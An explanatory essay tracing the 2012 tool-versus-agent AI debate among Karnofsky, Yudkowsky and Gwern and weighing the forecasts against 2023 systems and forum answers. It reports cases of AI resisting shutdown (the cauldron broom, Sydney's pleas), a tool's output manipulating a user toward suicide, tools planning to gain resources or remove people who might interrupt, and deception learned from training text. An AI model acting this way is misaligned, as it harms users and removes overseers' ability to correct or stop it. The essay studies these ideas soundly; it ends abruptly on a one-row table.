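# Ben West's 2023 question about the tool AI and agent AI predictions, and how they have fared

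## The 2012 dispute over whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent

On 8 April 2023, Ben West posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky had predicted in 2012 that advanced AI would by default be a tool, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen had objected. West asked whether eleven years had been enough to show who was right. The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where the original argument had taken place. Some have credited it to Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, but the forum copy is under West's name and Gooen's own list of posts does not include it.

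West asked because people on Twitter were arguing that Yudkowsky's past predictions had failed and that nobody should therefore trust him. West also wanted to know whether safety plans that rely on AI being tool-like were promising.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. A tool AI works out and displays answers or plans, and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI carries out the actions it chooses, without a person approving each one. Navigation software that shows a route is a tool, and a self-driving car that picks a route and drives it is an agent, though the two may share most of their code. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and designers may build a system to maximize that score. An oracle AI only answers questions, but writers often imagine it as having goals of its own, so Karnofsky insisted that a tool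 AI was different from an oracle.

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AGI. Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known researcher.

### Karnofsky's second objection

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. As he understood the institute's case, an AGI would have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world to maximize it, so somebody had to work out in advance a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in line with what humans want. He objected first that this would probably fail even if done well, and he put the chance of disaster above 90% for an AGI built on the best Friendliness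 theory people could produce. He also objected that the institute had assumed, without argument, that an AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function to its behavior after the fact, as to any behavior, but the program as a whole does not maximize anything, so Karnofsky argued that there was no reason to expect it to trick the user. He thought nearly all software was like this or could be. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could as easily have had it list its top candidate answers with a score for each.

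He then described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions, each with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes that calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well, while the agent executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to write.

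Karnofsky had drafted this as a program a year earlier, in an email of 18 May 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. The email belongs to a long exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish. Simplified, and applied to routes, the program runs like this:

```
score = make_score(what the user asked for)
for each route:
    outcome = predict(route, data)
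    if score(outcome) beats the leader: leader = route
report(leader)
```

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport. The first line turns that request into a score, the negative of the predicted travel time in minutes, so a shorter trip scores higher. The loop then checks three routes.

| Route checked | Predicted minutes | Score | Leader after this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| City center | 52 | −52 | City center |
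| Motorway | 34 | −34 | Motorway |
| River road | 41 | −41 | Motorway |

The last line displays the motorway at 34 minutes, perhaps with the other two routes underneath. A driver who hates motorways can take the river road instead and lose seven minutes. If we change `report(leader)` to `execute(leader)` and connect the program to a car, the program produces the same table, but the car sets off down the motorway. If the data missed a closed bridge, a driver reading the display could notice before leaving, while a passenger in the car would find out on the road. Most of Karnofsky's case for the safety of tools rests on this difference between reporting a result and acting on it.

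### Why the tool was his default

Karnofsky wrote that a tool-AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His first reason was that practically all software so far could run as a tool and usually did, and that such software kept outdoing people in new domains. His second was an intuition that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, in which case a programmer could always leave out the last step. He said he was "not highly confident" in this intuition. He also allowed that some paths to AGI, such as copying a human mind as a black box, might rule out a tool mode, but thought most of those would rule out Friendliness theory too.

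Karnofsky had heard three replies in conversation. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, as many people expected, and that this process would necessarily produce an agent. He doubted both claims. Self-improving algorithms had not produced many "explosions" so far, and a developer could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and stop with a better tool. He also expected that any program able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be clever enough to be enormously useful as a tool.

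Others pointed out that a system may need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a short list of harmless queries it may make, and otherwise displays a proposal for what to collect and why. He added that developers could grant more autonomy over time, domain by domain, removing particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. By a strict definition, a system that gathers data with nobody approving each step is already an agent for that part of its work. This matters for scoring his forecast, because it allowed for some movement toward agency, provided that the movement was slow and tested.

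The last reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. Karnofsky did not really deny this. He said that a programmer reckless enough to do so was unlikely to use Friendliness theory, and that the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable point about the value of the institute's research, but it does little to support the forecast of tool AI, since such a race would produce agents whether or not anyone had a Friendliness theory.

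### The exchange with Tallinn in 2011

West believed that the 2012 essay was the first statement of the distinction. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, puts it earlier: Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea to a July 2011 discussion of Karnofsky's talks with Tallinn that May, and adds that somebody had probably proposed it before. The earlier date is right. In the phone call of 10 May 2011 Karnofsky was already asking why a computer that calculates the results of possible actions could not "report this information rather than act on it", though he called this an oracle at the time and only later separated the two. (Gwern also dates the essay to May 2013, which is a slip; Karnofsky published it on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, and the replies followed within months.)

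*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reprints the objection in full, includes his discussion of a still older version of the dispute in Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of Friendliness". Yudkowsky considered an AI that just answers questions and has no goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think, that is, which knowledge to acquire and which of all possible answers to pick. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not weaken the comparison with ordinary software.

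In 2011, Tallinn worried mainly that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. Someone would only have to connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. His example was a loop that queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was "probably though not definitely" easy, but he doubted that people would want to. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

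The separability argument has a problem here because it works in both directions. If the last line of the program is independent of the rest, turning a tool into an agent takes as little effort as turning an agent into a tool. What gets built then depends on what people want. Tallinn thought groups with competing systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to strengthen their predictor, sabotage their rivals, and cut the time a system spends "waiting for next human interaction". Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because whoever first switched on such a system could use its advice to gain a decisive lead before any contest developed.

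Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the prediction function. Karnofsky thought it was the only part of his program that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected humans to write it by working out how people predict things and running the same method on better hardware. He said a program could in theory teach itself superhuman chess by trial and error, but that using this method for general intelligence would seem to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. In practice, he said, even the best chess programs had come mostly from people working out the right algorithm, as had the great majority of useful superhuman software. Tallinn replied that the word "predict" had come to hide every possible problem.

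### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong by the start of August 2012, and much of his reply was about the idea of a program that checks every possible action and keeps the best. No real planner can do this. Even route-finding software may use shortcuts that guarantee only a path within some known factor of the best one, and general problems are far harder. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much harder. It took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. There was still no practical way to compute the shortest solution for each position, even though anyone can check a proposed solution exactly. A planner working on open-ended problems will therefore return something that scores well and is also easy for its search method to find, a second condition that nobody wrote down.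 Yudkowsky added that a system able to beat humanity's record on such a problem would have to do original research and write its own code, which involves far more than scoring a list.

He thought the last line, `report`, was no easier. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner displayed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, no human could check how the protein folds. After people have had to take enough answers on faith, the designers will want to require that the system's plans be understandable, and the person's reaction then becomes part of what the system is scored on.

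Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show where this leads. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system displays a report, described as 99.999% reliable, that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The forecast is accurate, in a sense, because displaying it made it true. Scoring the system on how good the outcome is, instead of on how accurate the patient's beliefs are, would allow useful lies, and scoring it on the patient's happiness would favor persuading people to take drugs.

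A reader gave a fair answer to the disease example in a LessWrong thread, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, which also contains a longer version of the story. The reader argued that a proper tool would choose its answer in one process and decide how to present it in another, so that nothing selects the wording for its effect on the patient, but admitted that each such refinement made it less likely that almost all powerful AI of the near future would fit the description. Armstrong (2012) argued in *Tools versus agents* that summarizing the system's plans for people was nearly the whole problem. A powerful system's best plan would be a string of obscure steps, such as funding a particular laboratory or sending a particular email, so people could judge it only by its summary. A bad rule for writing summaries could put "kill all humans" at the top of the list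 under the label "cure all humans".

I think this part of the reply is a strong argument against the claim that tools are safe by construction, but much weaker evidence about what anyone would build.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software makes suggestions to people. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software advises them because that is the kind they see. In his view, developers involve a person when that person's judgment is worth the cost and delay, which it usually isn't. He noted that AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in a better Google Maps.

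In the comments, the two argued about whether existing software was a guide to advanced AI. Karnofsky said that developers had repeatedly made complicated programs understandable through good interfaces. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and any single recommendation was hard to explain. He thought that arguing from Google Maps to AGI meant picking a convenient comparison and refusing to consider others.

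### What each side forecast

Much of this exchange was not a forecast of which kind of AI people would build. Karnofsky claimed that a tool would be far safer than an agent, and complained that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design. Both points could be true even if everyone builds agents. Yudkowsky's central recommendation was that the world needs full-time specialists in AI safety, whichever kind people build.

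Karnofsky stated his forecast most clearly in the 2011 emails. He expected the first AGI to resemble Google Maps, and expected that people would not connect such a system to anything that acts until they were very confident that doing so was safe. The forecast was conditional, because he thought it likelier that narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed, or that the whole framework would turn out to be wrong. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the May call and leaned toward the latter. He thought the leading possibility was that concepts like "friendly AI" would not apply to what actually happened.

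Tallinn tried to quantify the disagreement. He read Karnofsky as at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Their disagreement about whether a tool would come first may be smaller than these numbers suggest, since someone could expect a tool first but still give all three a low probability because people would soon turn it into something else.

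Yudkowsky made weaker claims and did not predict that agents would prevail over tools. He called it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement. He also denied that tools were the obvious route, citing a long list of AI researchers and science fiction writers who had not settled on it. Armstrong came closer to predicting that agents would prevail when he wrote that an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. Gwern later predicted outright that agents would beat tools on both usefulness and intelligence.

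## Gwern's 2016 case that agents would win

Yudkowsky had denied only that tools were the obvious route to AGI, but four years later Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he lists under 2016 on his website, Gwern claimed that agents would be worth more to their users, so people would choose them. He also claimed that agents would be more intelligent, even at tasks such as classification and prediction, which seem to need no actions. He thought the second claim mattered more, and described the first as the one people commonly made.

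Gwern set no date for his predictions. He expected people to "systematically" prefer agents unless agents were "considerably worse". He also expected the best tool to be at most as capable as the best agent, and "probably worse, and possibly much worse".

Gwern has kept revising the essay, which makes it harder to score. The current copy discusses GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023, and a change to YouTube's recommendations that one of its engineers described in 2019. He deserves no credit for predicting these. The thesis has changed less, and the opening words that West quoted in April 2023 are still there. Gwern's newsletter also records his views at the time. In *2016 News*, he wrote that researchers were increasingly using reinforcement learning (RL) inside other AI systems, for example to control their memory. In RL, a system tries actions, and the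 training process adjusts it toward those that earn reward. A fair score should rest on the two claims and on arguments from work that existed by about 2016. Most of the arguments below meet that condition.

### Why agents would be worth more

The economic argument starts with the person who checks the machine's work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one step of a job. If the step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then for the whole job:

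```
speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

Suppose an AI works on a job for 50 seconds and a person then spends 50 seconds reviewing the result. However fast the AI becomes, the job will still take at least 50 seconds because of the review, so it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

Removing the person at the start doubles the speed. If engineers first make the AI's half ten times faster, the job takes 55 seconds with the review and 5 without it, so removing the person makes the job eleven times faster.

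| AI's part | Job with review | Job without review | Speedup from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 100 s | 50 s | 2 times |
| 5 s | 55 s | 5 s | 11 times |
| 0.5 s | 50.5 s | 0.5 s | 101 times |

As the AI improves, a firm gains more by dropping the review, so Gwern concluded that a firm might drop it even if the agent was worse in other respects. His example was high-frequency trading, where he thought no firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. He was not surprised by the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, because with so few people involved, it can be hard to find a fault before the losses mount.

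However, Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, and many jobs can wait. Once the AI's part is down to 5 seconds, ten reviewers working in parallel could keep up with it, though each job would still take 55 seconds. Their salaries would be a real cost to the firm, but a different problem from being late to every trade. And if the output is a list of drug candidates for a trial that will last years, 50 seconds of review makes almost no difference. We should therefore expect people to drop the review first where delay matters a lot, or where there are many decisions and each is worth little.

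A reviewer may also improve the result enough to justify the delay. Gwern argued from advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs, that the human contribution shrinks over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the programs and won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings in advance.

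Chess is a favorable example for Gwern because everybody agrees on who won and a lost game harms nobody, so players could easily learn that their own judgment had stopped helping. A hospital cannot learn this so easily. But Gwern also pointed out that reviewers lose their skills, as drivers do when they always follow GPS directions, and this could happen in a hospital too. Review would still take time but would no longer catch many errors.

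Gwern conceded that law, fear of rare disasters, and worries about many systems failing together (such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones) "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents. He insisted only that the pressure to adopt them would always be there. Slow adoption in medicine or the military therefore cannot refute him. It would count against him if capable agents were available in a market with few rules, where mistakes did little harm, and users still chose to approve every step.

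### Why agents would be more intelligent

Gwern's second claim depends on a broad meaning of "agent". He contrasted agents trained by RL with tools that learn only from a fixed body of data. Karnofsky's distinction was about who acts on the output. So a system can be an agent in Gwern's sense while it learns and a tool in Karnofsky's sense once people use it.

Gwern listed the levels at which a neural network can make choices instead of following a fixed procedure. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. One level is choosing what to compute. A network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of its input that matter most at each step, which helps translation software return to the relevant word in a long sentence. Some networks also choose how long to keep working on an input. Their designers add a small penalty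 for each extra round of computation, because a network trained only to avoid errors would spend as long as possible on every problem.

A learning system can also help design itself. Researchers usually use trial and error to choose how many layers a network has and how large each adjustment in training should be. By 2016 several groups had used RL to search through designs automatically. Gwern called their papers particularly surprising in his newsletter, because earlier work had suggested that this was years away.

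The gain is easiest to calculate at the level of active learning, which means choosing which data to learn from. Suppose a type of sensor fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test destroys one sensor. An engineer wants a rule that is wrong for at most 0.001 of that range, which means finding the threshold to within a tenth of a degree. If the engineer picks temperatures at random, this takes about 1,000 tests, because fewer would probably leave too wide a gap around the threshold.

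Choosing each temperature takes far fewer tests. If the true threshold is 30 degrees, a sensor tested at 50 fails, so the threshold must be at or below 50. The next, tested at 25, works. Sensors tested at 37.5 and then at 31.25 both fail, which leaves only the range from 25 to 31.25. Each test halves the range, and ten tests reduce it to 100/1,024 of a degree, just under a tenth. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. An error of one in a million would therefore take about a million random tests or 20 chosen ones.

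Gwern called this a toy problem, and the saving in tests can disappear when the problem changes slightly. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, by the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta, uses the threshold as its first example and then gives cases where choosing the tests hardly helps. Suppose the sensor fails only inside a single band a tenth of a degree wide, somewhere between 0 and 100. Each test in which the sensor works rules out one of 1,000 possible bands, so even a clever tester needs about 500 tests for an even chance of finding the right one. Dasgupta also assumed the answers are never wrong. In the threshold search, one faulty reading at 50 degrees could send all the later tests into the wrong half.

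Choosing ten tests does not require an agent either, because a tool could propose each temperature and wait for the engineer to approve it. Karnofsky had said a tool should collect data this way. Waiting for approval becomes impractical when a system has to make millions of choices.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, needed choices on that scale. Its developers first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games, and Gwern counted it as a tool at that stage. They then had it play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions absent from the human records. According to the newsletter, AlphaGo was at a low professional level in October 2015, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later, in a refined version, won 60 out of 60 fast online games, many against top players.

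Gwern thought that fixed data often lacks the examples a program needs to learn from. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their play contain few examples of how to respond to such mistakes, and a program trained only on those records can go badly wrong when an opponent makes one. Random data has a similar problem. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain almost no successes. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens, and try again.

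AlphaGo counts against one part of Karnofsky's 2011 view, that superhuman programs came mostly from people working out the right algorithm. It is weaker evidence against his forecast. AlphaGo practiced in a simulation with exact rules, where a bad move did no harm, and Karnofsky had objected that general intelligence would need such a simulation of the whole world. Although acting during training made AlphaGo stronger, the finished program could display its preferred move and leave a person to play it.

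Most of the levels on Gwern's list, such as attention and the search for better designs, involve choices made inside a computer that nobody would want to approve one by one. They are good evidence that systems do better when they can choose what to compute and what to learn from, but much weaker evidence that a system becomes smarter by sending emails or spending money without permission. Requiring a person's approval limits what a system can learn mainly when the information it needs comes from acting in the real world, and comes too fast for anyone to check each step.

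Gwern even questioned whether Google Maps was a tool. He assumed that Google constantly runs experiments on its users to increase usage. The routes it displays also change the traffic it then measures, so he suggested that one could call the whole system an agent with a hidden reward. By that standard, many commercial websites were already agents before Karnofsky made his forecast, and there would be no way to test it. Whether a person approves each action is a more useful test of agency.

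### The "trivial proof"

Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can choose to only communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The best strategy in a larger set cannot be worse than the best in a smaller set that it contains, so the agent does at least as well as the tool, and better where actions help.

This is correct about the best possible agent, but a developer has to use whatever agent training produces. To apply the argument to trained agents, Gwern stated that he needed to assume the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and is used for long enough that the benefits of experimenting outweigh the losses.

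Meeting those assumptions can be expensive. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests, and acting without approval saves $10 on 999 of them but causes a $20,000 loss on the last. A tool that always asks first neither gains nor loses money. An agent that has learned to stop and ask about the dangerous request ends $9,990 ahead, while an agent that has not learned this ends $10,010 behind. The second agent may have to cause the loss several times before it learns to ask. The proof shows that the first agent is possible, but not that anyone can train it at a reasonable price.

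The proof also doesn't establish how large the advantage is. Gwern acknowledged that a reader could accept it and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent, which is why he needed the examples from active learning and Go. He also wrote that agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data. But he expected them to perform better in the end, and thought the gap would probably grow as computers improved and tasks became harder and more valuable.

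### Two warnings from 2014

Gwern quotes a long passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a tool might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to search for one. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may begin by planning how to search, and the plan could include getting more computing power or removing people who might interrupt. Bostrom concludes that it might be better to build an agent from the start, because the programmers could more easily see which criteria would determine the result.

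Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) raises a similar worry about the advice a tool would give. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the most powerful of those resources may be the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. Without saying so openly, the plan might lead people to consult the tool often and always do what it recommends.

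One reader objected that a tool told to do something and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains. But a defender of the post granted that the real question was how far such a toy example applies to real systems, and another reader expected future tools to grow out of earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents. Bostrom and Armstrong both described dangers of very capable tools. Gwern's forecast does not depend on either danger being real, because he expected people to choose agents for ordinary reasons.

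### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky also revised his views in 2016, by which time he led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about whether advanced AI would share human values, and had thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for such a reason. He now believed that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that he had been wrong to read the experts' silence as a counterargument.

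He told the story in more detail in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and sensed that many in the field were uninterested in the problem but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised him most, because he had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. He saw none of them respond with anything like his tool-agent argument, so he thought it less likely that the distinction mattered.

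He listed what he had learned about the technology as a further, less important factor. He wrote that RL might make effective agents much quicker and easier to build than effective tools. He had also guessed that people would generally be able to see how a system reaches its answers, but he now thought that RL and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made this extremely hard. He had recognized both possibilities earlier but thought they were unlikely.

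In the same passage he said he did not think the tool approach had "no potential", only that he now saw a "greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible". This weakens the 2012 forecast but doesn't withdraw it, since someone who had been confident in tools could see more risk and still expect them to come first.

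## How the predictions were judged in 2021 and 2023

In late 2021, a LessWrong user asked in an open thread how Karnofsky's objections looked nine and a half years on. Gwern answered in November that his own rebuttal of them "still basically stands". His main evidence was about military drones. Officials had promised that a person would always authorize a drone's attacks, and Gwern had expected such promises to collapse within years. He wrote that fully autonomous drones were apparently now killing people in Libya, and that the US Department of Defense had retreated to principles such as being "equitable" or "traceable". In March 2021, the United Nations panel of experts on Libya had reported that one side used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone in this mode.

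If the promises were failing, that supported Gwern's prediction, because even his essay had conceded that fear and law might hold agents back in this kind of case. But a drone that picks targets is a narrow system, and Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI.

Gwern said he would now put more weight on GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first stage, an LLM learns from a fixed body of text, as the tools Gwern described in 2016 were supposed to. Yet GPT-3 could play the part of a person making plans. Gwern compared agency to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which software designed for something simpler often has by accident. Developers could therefore no longer assume that a system lacked agency just because they had not designed it to have any.

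In his essay, he had expected people to choose agents over tools, but now he thought they might get agency without choosing it. However, an LLM that writes out a character's plan has not carried out the plan, so by Karnofsky's distinction the LLM remains a tool until somebody connects it to something that acts.

### AI in April 2023

When West posted his question, GPT-4 was the most advanced AI open to the general public, according to *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023). Many people used it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, which answers a message and then waits for the next one. That is close to what Karnofsky had in mind.

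Programmers had already begun to remove the waiting. LangChain, a programming library developed by Harrison Chase, let a model alternate between reasoning in text and calling on outside software such as a search engine. AutoGPT ran a model in a loop and stored notes from earlier rounds to use in later ones. Simplified, such a program looks like this:

```
history = goal
repeat:
    step = model(history)
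    if step is "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(step)
    history = history + step + result
```

Suppose the goal is to email Ana the library's opening hours. In the first round, the model writes a search query, and the program runs the search and adds the result to the history. In the second, the model writes an email containing the hours, and the program sends it. In the third, the model writes "finished". The model has produced only text, but the program is an agent because it sent the email without anyone's approval. Adding one line that asks the user to confirm each step would make it a tool.

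This is almost the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011, when Karnofsky doubted that people would want to build one. By April 2023 hobbyists were building them for fun. The early ones did not work well, so people could reasonably see them either as unimpressive experiments in a world of tools or as the first steps toward agents.

### The answers on the EA Forum

West quoted Karnofsky's and Gwern's forecasts and summarized two of Yudkowsky's replies, that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously the way people should or will develop AGI. West did not judge the predictions. The two motives behind the question call for different evidence, because Yudkowsky's record depends on what he said in 2012, while a safety plan that relies on tool-like AI depends on what people will build next.

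JP Addison, a programmer who worked on the EA Forum, thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, with single systems useful for many things, but also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected that so much general ability would require agency. Addison softened the verdict after rereading Karnofsky, who had argued fairly narrowly that AI need not be agentic and seemed to have predicted the world of 2023 on that point. Addison still expected that AI would probably become agentic later.

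Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the description "extremely non-agentic". He argued that LLMs predict what humans write, and humans are pretty agentic. He also mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and had tried to persuade many users not to let anyone shut it down. Addison replied that these systems were agentic compared with a rock, but much less so than one would expect of an AI that could pass the law school admission test. ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, had needed to coax it into steps that a system with rudimentary agency should have taken unprompted.

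Sydney's pleas are weak evidence of agency in the sense of acting without approval. The chatbot had no way to prevent a shutdown, and a model that imitates human writing can produce a plea without any plan behind it. The pleas do show that a system that can only display text can still pressure the person reading it, which was Yudkowsky's worry in the story of the patient.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, looked at where AI was heading. He thought it "pretty clear" that the default path led to the kind of agentic AGI that MIRI had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate if they wanted to avoid building it. On 10 April 2023 he also described what would prove him wrong "in 5 more years", which is to say by April 2028. He would count himself very wrong and very surprised if all of the following were true of the most AGI-like systems:

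- They were still "basically autocomplete".
- They could not take long series of actions, receiving new input after each one, with humans out of the loop.
- They could not do online learning, meaning that they could not go on learning while in use.
- None of this was due to people coordinating to slow progress toward agentic AGI.

Kokotajlo was unusual in naming a date and observable conditions. But the test is lenient, because he fails it only if every condition holds. He would not fail, for example, if systems could act alone for long stretches but learned nothing between jobs. Under the last condition, he also would not fail if governments or companies agreed to hold agents back, which is fair, since he was forecasting what would happen without such an agreement.

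RobertM, a LessWrong developer, thought the distinction between tool AI and agent AI was "basically confused" and was unsure how to score predictions that depended on it. On this view, if training produces a system that beats humans at making plans that affect the world in specific ways, it hardly matters whether the developers connect it to anything that acts. The danger lies in answers good enough to steer the future toward a narrow target. The system must be aiming at something, and calling it a tool does not make that aim good. RobertM also expected that if the developers left the system unconnected, people on the internet would quickly connect it.

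The loop programs support the last point, since turning GPT-4 into an agent took a few lines of code. The rest is a safety argument that applies only if the planner is so good that a person reviewing its plans could not catch the bad ones. RobertM supported it by quoting Gwern, who later wrote that a reviewer may miss a dangerous answer and that people who come to trust a tool will check it less. GPT-4 was well short of that level. A person who read its draft email before sending it could still catch most of the errors that mattered, so the distinction between tools and agents made a practical difference for the systems of 2023.

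Another answer, from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, only noted that Karnofsky's own beliefs had changed a lot since 2012.

### The LessWrong answers and the cauldron

One LessWrong user credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning in the end. They said people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it. This view treats Karnofsky's forecast as a description of the first stage, before agents. Karnofsky, however, had expected people to keep general AI unconnected until they were very confident that connecting it was safe, and the loop programs appeared within weeks of GPT-4.

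A longer argument in the same discussion began with one participant's remark that getting a LangChain-style agent to do what its user intends seemed about as hard as stating the intention in plain English. The participant compared this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

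Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and the broom acts to maximize its expected score. After a few trips it is 99% sure the cauldron is full, so its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket might raise this to 0.999. The wet floor does not affect the score, so the broom keeps pouring. A clever enough broom would also try to avoid being switched off, since that would lower the chance of a full cauldron.

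Soares said that a solution to the second problem would need to let an operator switch the system from its normal goal to a goal of suspending itself. The system should have no incentive to control which goal is active, but should have an incentive to avoid breaking the switch by accident. MIRI had found no way to meet all of these requirements at once.

The LessWrong user asked whether anyone doubted that, with a few small advances, an LLM in a robot would fill a cauldron when asked, without flooding the room, and stop if told to. ChatGPT already handled most requests with this kind of common sense. The user answered the possible objection that Soares's problem arises only for superintelligent systems by saying that the story was about the difficulty of giving a generally intelligent system any common-sense goal. GPT-4 should therefore already have been making many foolish errors by taking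 instructions too literally, but it mostly wasn't.

Someone else suggested that ChatGPT understood requests because its training began with imitating how people write, and that a person who asks for a full cauldron only wants one that is full enough. Another person worried that a model could also learn deception from its training text, and might then show people only some of what it was doing. A third wrote that none of this would matter if someone trained a system to plan desperately toward one simple goal.

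The argument is part of a wider debate. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* reports that many people have asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should change their views, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits pretty well. In a related exchange, someone who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example said that critics had misread it. This person described it as a toy problem that exposed a gap in theory, since nobody could write a simple formal description of a system that would fill the cauldron and do nothing drastic. Soares had also added qualifications, such as "if the system is smart enough to recognize that shutdown will lower its score". The critic replied that GPT-4 was roughly an AGI, and that MIRI had in fact claimed that nobody knew how to make an AGI do bounded everyday tasks safely.

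The defense is convincing about the theoretical gap, which ChatGPT did nothing to close. But ChatGPT did show that a fairly general AI could follow everyday instructions without anyone writing down a complete score for it to maximize, and readers of the story had little reason to expect this. The imagined robot matters to West's question because it is an agent, filling the cauldron without asking permission for each step. If the robot would behave as sensibly as the LessWrong user expected, people could build agents, as Gwern predicted they would, without getting the kind that Karnofsky and MIRI had both feared in 2012.

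### Different claims, different verdicts

| Answer | Claim scored | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2021 | Promises of human approval will not last | Right, going by drones |
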